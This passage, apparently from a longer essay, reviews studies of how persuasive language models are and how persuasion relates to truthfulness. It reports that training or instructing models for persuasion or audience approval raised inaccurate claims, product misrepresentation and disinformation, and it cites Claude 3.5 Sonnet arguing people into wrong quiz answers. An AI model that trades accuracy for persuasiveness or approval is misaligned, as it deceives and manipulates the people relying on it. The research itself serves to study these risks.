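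Among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. For two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

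The decline in accuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. These conversations therefore had about 6.6 inaccurate claims each instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

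False claims were not more persuasive than true ones. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. Claims seem to have persuaded people whether or not they were true, much as the fourth premise assumes. A model that doesn't have to check its facts can supply claims more easily.

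*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to compete for an audience with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A language model played 20 people who each chose between two messages, and training reinforced the messages that the majority preferred. Another language model looked for false or harmful content, for example by comparing a sales pitch with the product description. Such content became more common in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

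Even the large relative increases were often small in absolute terms. In the sales task, one method raised the Qwen model's rate of misrepresentation by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, and its win rate barely rose. With another method, the Llama model's win rate rose by 5.9 points while its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That 0.32-point increase is too small to explain most of the gain in wins. On social media, the same Llama model became more popular while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Competing for approval thus tended to make the models less truthful, but their gains usually did not come from lying.

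Political opinions and purchases have no answer key, so neither study shows whether persuasion leads people to choose wrong answers to factual questions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz. People answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Those who worked alone were right 70% of the time. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion, and the researchers chose at random whether the persuader had to argue for the correct or the wrong answer.

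| Persuader | People who followed advice toward the correct answer | People who followed advice toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Both persuaders were much more convincing when they argued for the correct answer. A generator that knew the answers and was rewarded whenever people followed its advice would get almost twice as much reward by arguing for the correct option as for an incorrect one. One that did not know them would still do best to guess and argue confidently for its guess, since people would follow its advice about two thirds of the time.

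Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for correct ones (3.5 points), partly because people already followed most of the correct advice, which left less room for improvement. The difference is smaller when measured in odds. The odds that people would follow the advice were 54% higher with Claude than with a human when the advice was wrong, and 36% higher when it was correct. Greater skill at persuasion may have helped wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. It helped correct answers more in the story debates of Khan and colleagues, but there the judges heard both sides and could rely on verified quotations.

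People also became more cautious during the quiz. With each question, they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, while their willingness to follow its correct advice did not clearly decline. A reward model that stays fixed during training cannot adjust this way.
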